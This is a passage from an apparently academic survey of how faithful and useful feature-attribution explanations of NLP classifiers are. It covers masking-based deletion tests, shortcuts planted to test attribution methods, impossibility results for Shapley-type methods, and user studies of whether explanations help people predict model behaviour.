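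Training on gaps also changed which explanation method scored better. Anchors looks for a few words that keep the prediction fixed whatever surrounds them. On sentence pairs, it had a better average sufficiency than LIME for ordinary BERT classifiers (11.9 against 20.0, in percentage points, where lower is better). For classifiers trained on gaps, LIME did better, with 27.1 against 31.0 for Anchors. Scores often got worse for the classifiers trained on gaps, since it is easier to find fragments that push an ordinary classifier towards 0% or 100%. Hase and colleagues warn against preferring ordinary classifiers on the grounds that they are easier to explain.

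Madsen and colleagues developed the idea further with RoBERTa. They masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in half of each training batch and left the other half intact. Performance on intact text did not drop on average across 16 datasets, but training took about twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed to converge on two artificial tasks.

Madsen and colleagues checked in two ways whether the classifiers had become used to masked words. The first check used fully masked texts. These contain no information except their length, so a classifier should do at least as well on them as it would by always guessing the most common label. Classifiers trained on masks reached that level, but ordinary classifiers did worse. The second check compared the network's internal vectors for a masked text with those for masked texts set aside earlier, and flagged unusual ones.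 Only the classifiers trained on masks passed it consistently. They acknowledge that a statistical test's failure to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists.

With such a classifier, no retraining is necessary. A program masks the top 10% of the words, computes the scores again, masks the next 10% and so on. The area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking measures faithfulness. These are the areas for short film reviews, in percentage points:

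| Method | With signs | Ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | – | 12.2 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Beam search for the best order | 56.4 | – |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that masking-based methods are consistently the most faithful, but the two leave-one-out figures suggest some caution about the size of that lead. Both figures come from the same numbers, but ignoring the signs cuts the area by two thirds. A program that knows the signs can mask the words that support the label and leave those that oppose it, which pushes the classifier towards the opposite label. Without signs, leave-one-out is only slightly ahead of integrated gradients and the gradient norm.

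This approach doesn't help explain an existing classifier that was fine-tuned without masks. It may also change the classifier's behavior, because training on texts with gaps makes it predict the label from whatever words remain, which can include words it would not use in a complete text.

A team at Guide Labs has since applied the principle to a model that generates text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, which learns in pretraining to restore masked tokens, so a mask is a normal part of its input. They define faithfulness only in relation to a stated family of interventions, such as replacing a token with the mask, and set two conditions. One, which they call validity, is that training must have prepared the model for those interventions. The other, agreement, is that the scores must predict their effects.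 If $\Delta$ is the observed change in the logit and $\hat\Delta$ the change that the scores imply, then

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

for some tolerance $\xi$.

Of the two conditions, training on masks secures only validity. The paper scores a token by how much the logit changes when the mask replaces it, which is leave-one-out. The score therefore always agrees with the effect of masking that one token, but it can disagree badly with the effect of masking several. Training on masks would not fix this for the OR classifier, where leave-one-out gives both words a score of 0 even though masking both changes the label.

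### Comparing methods at equal strength

A test can also be unfair because it removes more text for one method than for another. Taking the top 10% of words for every method avoids this, but it ignores the size of the scores. In 2024 Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test for language models. It scales each token's score to between 0 and 1, keeps the token with that probability, and sets the embeddings of the other tokens to zero.

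Let $D$ be the distance between the model's next-word probabilities before and after this change, and $D_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. Soft sufficiency is

$$\frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D)}{D_0}$$

so it is 1 if the surviving tokens preserve the output completely, and here higher is better. Soft comprehensiveness uses the opposite probabilities, which removes high-scoring tokens most often, and divides the resulting distance by $D_0$.

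Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method can do well simply by giving high scores to everything. It then keeps more of the text, and more text preserves more of the output. Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

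$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose the five words of our review have scores of 0.81, 0.64, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, so 1.8 words remain on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores become 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and 2.6 words remain on average. The ranking stays the same, and setting another method to the same average makes its perturbation equally strong. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve.

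The table shows soft sufficiency for Llama 3.1 8B on long film reviews, with each method's rank among eight in brackets. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing measures the effect of setting a token's representation to zero.

| | Tokens kept, uncorrected | Uncorrected score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 (1) | 0.590 (3) |
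| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 (2) | 0.551 (8) |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 (3) | 0.585 (4) |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 (7) | 0.603 (1) |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 (8) | 0.592 (2) |

Before the correction, random numbers rank above every established method, which is enough to discredit the original score. After the correction, random numbers rank last, and the two methods that had ranked lowest move to the top.

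The corrected comprehensiveness results are less reassuring. On the same reviews, random scores reached 0.412, slightly more than the 0.399 to 0.410 reached by the four gradient methods that Huang and Chan compared, including integrated gradients. Either those methods are poor at finding all the evidence in a long review, or they find it and the test can't detect that. The correction also doesn't solve the problem of odd inputs, since the test still sets embeddings to zero in models that never trained on such inputs. Huang and Chan acknowledge that these inputs may differ from natural text.

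### When a method resembles its test

Comprehensiveness measures how much a model's prediction changes when several words are removed, and leave-one-out scores each word by the same kind of change when only that word is removed. Leave-one-out's success on comprehensiveness is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence that the method would do well on a different kind of test. LIME has a similar advantage in ERASER because it fits its scores to texts with missing words.

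Hase and colleagues searched directly for the words that give the best test score. Their simplest method samples random selections of words and keeps the best. With the same computing budget, typically 1,000 passes through the model, this random search had better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons. A more careful search, which starts from ten random selections and changes them one step at a time, improved comprehensiveness over LIME by up to 20.8 points.

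Searching for words whose removal lowers the model's confidence is the right method if a good explanation is defined as a set of such words. Its results are then as real as a valid counterfactual edit. Hase and colleagues recommend the search on this basis for classifiers trained on texts with gaps. But the search can't provide evidence that the definition is good. For example, Feng and colleagues' "did" would be an excellent result for a search that optimises sufficiency.

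A method that resembles the deletion test does not always score best on it. Huang and Chan expect Value Zeroing to be the theoretical upper bound in deletion tests that measure changes in probability, but their own test counted changed labels. Value Zeroing had the best average for Llama over three datasets. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, however, it scored 0.249, close to random scores (0.229) and well below DeepLIFT, a gradient-like method (0.296). Two likely reasons are the switch from probabilities to labels and the fact that Value Zeroing measures tokens one at a time, while the test removes many together.

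Tuning can also introduce circularity. Huang and Chan chose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines separately for each model and dataset, based on its results on their corrected measures. For Llama, it had the highest average comprehensiveness of nine methods, 0.919 against 0.887 for DeepLIFT. Most of that lead comes from the dataset of yes-or-no questions, where scores are several times larger than elsewhere, and without it Grad-ELLM would rank fourth. Tests in which researchers plant a known cause in the data avoid some of this circularity, because they don't use deletion to determine the correct answer.

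### A claim about one kind of change

When words are removed from a text, the model normally computes new attention weights, so it can shift attention to other words. Huang and Chan also ran their test with the weights frozen at their values for the intact text. This moved Grad-ELLM from first to seventh place in comprehensiveness for Llama, and Value Zeroing from eighth to first.

Both rankings are valid because they measure different things. The test with new weights measures how well the model can perform without the removed words, while the test with frozen weights measures how much the content of those words contributed along the routes the model originally used. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful, and differences like this are one likely reason.

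A deletion test therefore supports a claim about one model and one kind of change. For the review, it might show that masking "superb" and "moving" lowers this classifier's probability of "positive" by 58 points, compared with 3 points for masking two random words. That result holds however odd the masked text is. If the classifier was also trained on masked texts, the drop is better evidence that masking removed information it had been using. Masking doesn't show how the classifier would respond if "dull" replaced "superb", which would need a separate test.

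## Do the methods find the cause when it is known in advance?

A BERT classifier labelled a film-review sentence containing the word "eastwood". The gradient norm gave this word the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. As Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) point out in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, a developer who suspects that the classifier associates certain names with a label cannot tell from these four explanations whether the sentence supports that suspicion.

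Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all accepted that different methods score features on different scales. They counted it as disagreement when two methods chose different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs.

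Krishna and colleagues measured how well six methods agree on an LSTM that sorts news sentences by topic. They compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words appeared in both lists at the same position. That measure is strict, since one extra word at the top of a list shifts all the others down a place. But even ignoring position, gradients and gradient times input, which are closely related methods, shared only 61% of their top words. Two random lists would share about 25%.

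Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. Choosing whatever most methods agree on isn't safe either, because they may share a flaw. Developers can also train a model so that the methods agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement to the training objective, which lets developers adjust how much the methods disagree.

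Deletion tests don't rely on agreement between methods, but their results depend on how a model reacts to damaged text. Another way to test an explanation is to build the cause of the prediction into the model and check whether the explanation finds it.

### Planting a shortcut in the training data

Bastings and colleagues planted marker tokens that occurred nowhere in the original data. They took a random text, inserted markers at random positions and set the label according to a rule, whatever the text said. These artificial examples made each dataset 20% larger. The researchers used three rules:

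- **One marker.** One token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Marker in context.** The same tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For the second and third rules, they also put single markers into some ordinary texts without changing the label. One marker was not enough to determine the label, so the classifier had to learn the combination.

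Planting a rule doesn't guarantee that a classifier learns it, so the classifiers were tested on new texts where the markers determined the label. Classifiers trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate. Classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in the new texts predicted the label. A standard test would not have exposed the shortcut, because accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

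In about half the artificial texts, the original words support the same label as the markers, so those words could also contribute to the output. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test on texts where the markers always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

### Which methods found the markers?

Each method's score is its precision, the share of its top-ranked tokens that were markers. Only the top token counted for the first rule, and the top two counted for the others. The table gives precision on long film reviews, using one of the better settings for integrated gradients and for LIME. A random ranking scores at most 0.01.

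| | One marker | Marker in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
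| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The gradient norm was clearly the best method for BERT, although some researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. For the LSTM, it typically found only one of the two tokens and could miss even a single marker, with a precision of 0.37 on a dataset of toxic comments. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy.

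Success on the simplest rule didn't carry over to the others. With the LSTM, gradient times input found the marker every time when the rule depended on one token, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the rule needed a second. A reader would have had to go through 212 tokens of its ranking, on average, to find both, compared with 161 for a random ranking.

Easily overlooked settings mattered as much as the choice of method. When a single marker was planted in a long review, integrated gradients on BERT had a precision of 0.99 with mask tokens as the baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding tokens. Averaging the components of each gradient, instead of taking its norm, cut precision from 0.99 to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues think this is why another team, which had averaged the components, found planted tokens only 12% to 13% of the time.

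With planted markers, the methods rank differently than in Madsen and colleagues' masking tests on RoBERTa, where leave-one-out and signed integrated gradients did far better than the gradient norm. One likely reason is that a planted marker always supports the label, so a method can pass the test without distinguishing evidence for the label from evidence against it. That distinction matters in an ordinary review that mixes praise and complaints. Each classifier was also trained only once, so it is unknown how much the planted-marker results would vary between training runs.

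### A planted phrase and counterfactual edits

Ross and colleagues tested their editor, MiCE, on a planted fault too. They chose training passages from the RACE reading exercises in which one sentence contained the correct answer, and put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before that sentence. The phrase appeared in 10% of the training data, and they hoped the classifier would learn to choose the answer closest to the phrase. This classifier and a normal one both scored 84% on the test, so accuracy did not reveal which was faulty.

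Ross and colleagues report that 17.2% of MiCE's edits for the faulty classifier contained the planted phrase. In one passage, all four of a man's children go to the same university. To change the answer from "all" to "three", MiCE inserted a sentence that began with the planted phrase and said that three of them got good marks there. The classifier then answered "three", although the passage still said that all of them went.

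At that rate, a developer who read 20 randomly chosen edits would have a 98% chance of seeing the phrase at least once, and would see it three or four times on average. Ross and colleagues stress that the original passage did not contain the phrase. An attribution can score only words that are present, so highlighting that passage could not have revealed the fault. Highlights could reveal it in passages that do contain the phrase, if the developer happened to look at one.

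This evidence is weaker than it appears. As with the ratings, the editor may write the phrase only because it was common in its training data. Ross and colleagues give no matching figure for an editor with the same training and a normal classifier. The example also adds the word "three", and either addition could have changed the answer. A developer can test this by deleting only the phrase from the edited text and rerunning the classifier.

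### Faults that nobody suspects

Researchers in these tests knew what to look for, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations also help people who don't. They used only images, specifically X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the planted signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

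When an image contained the tag, the attribution maps usually highlighted it, but they also did so when the model did not use the tag. The table compares each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| | Model uses the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays, gradients | 0.51 | 0.42 |
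| Knee X-rays, integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs, gradients | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For the dog photographs, the two columns are nearly the same, so a highlighted tag is almost no evidence of whether the model uses it. A test like Bastings and colleagues' can't detect this failure, because it scores explanations only for models that have learned the shortcut. The blurred background was harder still to find, and the attributions didn't reliably reveal it even in images that contained it.

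An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the faulty model's maps of clean images with the normal model's, and concluded that an engineer would not notice the fault from the maps. Their numbers are more ambiguous. For gradients and integrated gradients, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by their own guide, so the maps did differ. But an engineer usually has no normal model for comparison, and a difference between maps of clean images wouldn't show that a tag was the cause. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from faulty and normal models, and argues that some explanations may be effective against unknown faults after all.

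Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without a warning about possible faults, the median for the faulty model was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw attributions. The attributions made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. With a warning, the median was still 3 with attributions, and it fell to 2 only with a method that measures how much the output depends on a concept the user names.

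They advise using attributions to confirm a suspicion, on inputs that contain the suspected signal. For a review classifier, that would mean first suspecting that it relies on ratings, then explaining its predictions on reviews that include one. Text also has rough equivalents of a blurred background, such as a review's length or formality, which no single word determines.

### Opposite behaviour, same score

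Planted faults can show that a method fails in particular cases. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a whole family of methods can't reliably answer certain questions. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, which computes Shapley values.

The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

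Suppose two loan models use only income, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant is at 1. The first is $f(x) = x$. The second rises as $3x$ until $x = 0.5$ and then falls as $2 - x$. Both give 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so any complete method must give income a score of 1 in both. But a slightly higher income would help the applicant under the first model and hurt under the second, so an applicant who knows only that score can't tell which effect it would have.

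The proof generalises this trick. For any behaviour near the input, such as rising, falling or staying flat, one can build a model that depends on one feature and behaves that way there. Linearity reduces the problem to that feature, and completeness then makes its score equal to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline. One can therefore give the score any value by changing the function far from the input, without changing the behaviour nearby.

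This works only if the possible models are varied enough to allow such bending, as neural networks of reasonable size are. The feature must also be able to vary around its current value, and some of the baseline must lie outside that neighbourhood. The result then reads

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who has to decide whether a model's output rises or falls has some probability of being correct for the rising model that is hardest to judge, and another for the hardest falling model. A coin flip gives one half for each, and always answering "rises" gives 1 and 0. Both pairs add up to 1, and no rule based on the scores can give a higher total.

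The worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a very simple family of curves, the sign of the score contradicted the slope in 25% to 50% of models. In trained networks, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on both tabular data and images. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data but not on images. The theorem also doesn't apply to the plain gradient for sufficiently small changes, since the gradient measures the slope at the input and needs no baseline.

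None of these experiments used text, and the theorem doesn't apply directly to text. Bilodeau and colleagues state it for continuous features and say it extends to features with more than a few distinct values. A feature that records whether a word is present has only two values, but Shapley values failed in a similar way on such features when they gave the OR and AND classifiers the same scores. Replacing a word with any of thousands of others is closer to the theorem's setting.

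Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the model enough times to answer it. They did this in their own experiments to get the correct answers against which they judged the methods. For each feature, they made 20 copies of the input, varied that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. Mayne and colleagues went further and ran models on every possible input. For a review, a user could replace "superb" with 20 other adjectives and count how often the label changes. This would measure the effect of replacing that word in that review, but not the effect of changing several words at once.

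### Importance and direction inside GPT-2

An attribution can be wrong about how much something matters, or about whether it pushes the output up or down. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) measures the two errors separately. It scores internal features of the smallest GPT-2 instead of words. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's vector as a list of 32,768 values, most of them zero.

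Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict a film review's sentiment from these features. One probe was a weighted sum and the other was a small neural network. They explained the probes' outputs with SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how much the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" changed. The table gives the rank correlation between the methods' scores for the features and the measured changes, first ignoring signs and then including them.

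| | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weighted sum, the probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural probe, SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural probe, integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |

SHAP had some success at ranking features by importance but none at predicting direction. For the weighted sum, the probe's raw weights predicted direction with some success but failed to rank importance. Only the three importance figures for SHAP and integrated gradients and the 0.41 for direction are statistically reliable. For the neural probe, the three attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, well above their correlation with the measured effects, so judging them by their agreement would have greatly overstated their accuracy.

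The failure on direction probably has a simpler cause than a flaw in SHAP. The scores in the table are averages over many sentences, and for the weighted sum Xie and Al-Moubayed show that the average is

$$w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ its mean value in 2,000 test sentences and $\mu_j$ its mean in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference in brackets should be close to zero, and its sign is largely chance. Multiplying by it scrambles the sign of the weight. Scores for single sentences avoid this averaging and did predict direction better, but only weakly. Among features active in the sentence, the correlation was 0.14 for the weighted sum and 0.09 for the neural probe.

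The experiment also uses SHAP to explain a probe but intervenes on GPT-2. SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still predict GPT-2's behaviour badly if the probe relies on features that GPT-2 doesn't use to produce its next word. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using a probe's attributions to explain GPT-2 than against using SHAP to explain the probe.

In a further test, Xie and Al-Moubayed made a known change to the text, either adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence or deleting the only sentiment word from another. They then checked whether the scores ranked the features whose values had changed above those that had not. A changed feature outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time for additions but only 52% for deletions (chance is 50%). They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Position may also matter, because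 they read the features at the end, where the added clause always came, while a deleted word could be anywhere.

### Planted and natural causes

Planted markers resemble some natural faults. Bastings and colleagues modelled their two-token rules on the numeric ratings that film-review classifiers use. The "3" in "3 out of 10" doesn't indicate a bad review by itself, and the same tokens in another order or far apart don't indicate one either. They also cite toxicity classifiers that react to words for social identities, which resembles the single-marker rule.

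A planted marker always decides the label and has no substitute, whereas a natural clue, such as a rating of 7/10, usually occurs alongside praise that supports the same label. None of the three rules includes redundant clues, as the OR classifier does, although they are common in real reviews. The markers are also new tokens used only to signal the label, so training may give them unusual embeddings that make them easy to find. Ross and colleagues' phrase is more realistic in this respect because it consists of ordinary words.

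Failure on such an easy test is therefore more informative than success. If gradient times input ranks other words above a marker that alone decides BERT's label, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtler cause. The gradient norm's precision of 0.99 on this test doesn't guarantee the same precision on natural clues. A developer who suspects a particular kind of shortcut can make the test more like their own case by planting a shortcut of that kind in their data, training the same type of classifier, and using whichever method finds the planted shortcut best.

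An attribution method can score perfectly and still leave part of the rule unexplained. For the ordered pair, the ideal attribution highlights both markers, but it looks the same whichever rule connects them. Swapping the markers and rerunning the classifier reverses the label, which shows that their order matters.

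## Do these explanations help people predict a model's behaviour or find its faults?

Even when an attribution method ranks a planted marker first, readers may misread the highlights or draw the wrong conclusion from them. Researchers test for this by measuring simulatability, which is how well a person who has seen an explanation can predict the model's output on other inputs. Participants must predict that output even when they expect it to be wrong. Simulatability differs from trust, which is their willingness to rely on the model, and from satisfaction, which is how good they think the explanation is.

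The test has two common versions. In forward simulation, people study examples with explanations and then predict the model's output for new texts. In counterfactual simulation, they see a text, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that text. In both, the benefit of the explanations is the difference between people's accuracy with and without them.

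A poorly designed test can make useless explanations look helpful. LIME, for example, reports a predicted probability, so a person who sees LIME's explanation of a text already knows which label the classifier predicted. And if a classifier is right 90% of the time, a person can ignore the explanations, give the true label, and still match the classifier's prediction 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal (2020) designed their tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI* to prevent both problems. Participants never saw an explanation of the text they were judging, and half of the classifier's predictions were wrong, so giving the true label was no better than guessing.

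### Clear gains on tables but not on text

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted how a BiLSTM would label sentences from film reviews, and others predicted the output of a network that uses personal records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Each test used one of five types of explanation: LIME, Anchors, a model that shows the most similar of its stored examples, a counterfactual edit shown one change at a time, or a combination of all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

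| | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Similar example | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Counterfactual edit | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Without explanations, participants were right 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on income records. The only statistically reliable improvement in the table is from LIME on income records, but the intervals are wide enough that LIME could still have improved accuracy on reviews by ten points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by type of test, similar examples improved counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points. That makes two significant results in 20 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about one.

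In one case where the explanations failed, the BiLSTM labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. The label changed to negative when "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". Only 7 of 13 answers were correct after participants had seen explanations. Anchors had given "bittersweet" as the condition for the positive label, so its explanation did not cover a sentence without that word. LIME had given every listed word a tiny weight, so none of the changes looked important. The counterfactual edit was another odd sentence with a negative label, and participants could not judge whether it resembled the altered version in the ways that affected the network's prediction.

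### Editing reviews to change the output

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked 173 crowdworkers both to predict and to manipulate classifiers that labelled hotel reviews genuine or fake. People label these reviews correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 89.8% for BERT, so participants had few reliable ideas of their own about which words matter.

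In each round, a participant guessed the label and then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the reviewer's opinion of the hotel. Participants could see the confidence update as they edited. They also saw highlighted words after guessing in 20 practice rounds, but not in 10 test rounds.

Two groups received a different type of explanation. Arora and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which gives each word a single fixed weight, to imitate BERT's labels on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. It matched BERT on 88.2% of them. One group saw highlights based on its weights. The other also saw a list of the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each label. These are the results for BERT:

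| Explanation in practice rounds | Labels guessed correctly | Labels flipped, practice | Labels flipped, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Linear imitation | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Linear imitation and word lists | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses of the model's labels. Integrated gradients helped participants flip labels while the highlights were visible, but not in the test rounds. In those rounds, only the group given word lists flipped significantly more labels than the control group, which had seen no explanations.

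Arora and colleagues had expected that people might learn a few associations without understanding how they combine. Someone who knows that BERT associates "my family" with fake reviews can delete the phrase to lower BERT's confidence that a review is fake, but predicting the label requires weighing the phrase against everything else in the review. Knowing the associations may be enough to find faults, since each successful flip that leaves the reviewer's opinion unchanged is an adversarial example. The lists also describe BERT's behaviour over thousands of reviews, while LIME and integrated gradients explain one review at a time, so participants using those methods had to work out any general pattern themselves.

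Participants paid attention to highlights whether or not these were useful. With LIME, 67% of the first words they replaced were among the top fifth by score, compared with 51% for integrated gradients. But editing LIME's words reduced BERT's confidence less. Arora and colleagues also report that highlights helped people manipulate a linear classifier in the test rounds. They call this result significant at the 5% level, but the 95% interval in their table includes zero (−0.2 to 6.0 points of confidence).

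### Misreading highlighted words

People can also misjudge the importance a highlight assigns to a word. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 review sentences each, with every word shaded according to its score. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The scores were random, and so unrelated to word length. If people rated long words higher than short ones with the same shade, the cause had to be the display or the readers.

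The shade had by far the largest effect on participants' ratings, so they did use the highlights. But ratings also rose with a word's length, up to about eight characters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Ratings were lower in long sentences and rose during the experiment. Strongly positive or negative words were rated higher than their shade justified. Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants partly rated which words would matter to themselves. One participant gave a full stop only 3 out of 7, despite its red shading, because it was unclear why it would be important.

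That habit can make faults harder to find. If a classifier does depend on full stops, the highlight that reveals this is the one a reader is most likely to discount. The statistical evidence for the habit is limited, however. When Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 60 people and scores from integrated gradients, the effect of word length recurred but the effect of positive and negative words did not. The word-length effect also appeared among 25 German speakers who rated words in a fact-checking task. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found it again in Wikipedia sentences, with both random scores and SHAP.

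When Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with bars of the same width for every word, the effect of word length disappeared, but readers still judged each word relative to the others in its sentence. Adjusting the colours to compensate for predicted misreadings stopped the drift over time but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. The study measured only how people read the scores, not whether misreading them led to worse predictions about a model.

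### Highlights or counterfactuals?

Unlike an attribution heatmap, a counterfactual edit has no shading for people to misread, but there is little evidence on whether people learn more from it. By 2021, researchers had published about 100 methods for generating counterfactual explanations, for all kinds of data, and had tested only 21% of them on users. Seven of the papers compared one method with another in a user study.

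Hase and Bansal's experiment includes both types of explanation. On film reviews, neither LIME nor the counterfactual edit clearly changed participants' accuracy, and the intervals overlap almost completely. Participants gave LIME an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 and the edit 3.9.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, report a clear advantage for counterfactuals, but their study used photographs of birds. Their "attention" explanations are maps of the image regions important to VGG-16, an image classifier, rather than attention weights from a transformer. The maps were produced by methods such as LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and SmoothGrad. The researchers divided 180 psychology students into nine groups. Five groups saw these maps, three saw other explanations, and one saw only the classifier's predictions.

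The study's main measure, "justified trust", reflects how accurately participants predicted the classifier's performance more than how much they trusted it. It combines the share of correctly classified images that a participant expected the classifier to get right with the share of misclassified images that the participant expected it to get wrong. Students who saw maps did no better than those who saw no explanation. Those who saw counterfactual images, or scores for concepts such as stripes, did significantly better than the groups with maps. Akula and Zhu don't give the figures.

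In another test, students rated the reliability of three classifiers whose order of quality was already known. Counterfactuals helped most, and the maps were again no better than no explanation. The advantage of counterfactuals may be smaller for text, because a highlighted word is already fairly specific, whereas a map can mark a bird's head without showing whether its colour or its shape mattered.

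More recent studies of counterfactuals tend to measure what people like. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked 20 crowdworkers to choose between explanations that suggest how to get a better decision from a model. Their choices agreed with a standard measure of closeness to the original in only 63.8% of cases. People therefore often prefer a change other than the smallest, possibly because some small changes take a lot of effort in real life. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed 206 people's ratings of their overall satisfaction and of seven qualities, including feasibility, completeness and trust. With feasibility and trust excluded, the other ratings still accounted for 58% of the variation in satisfaction. Neither result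 shows whether the participants could have predicted the model's behaviour.

### More confidence, hardly more accuracy

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which may be more persuasive than highlights. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations helped 28 students predict GPT-4's answers. The students saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered version. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its answer to the original question.

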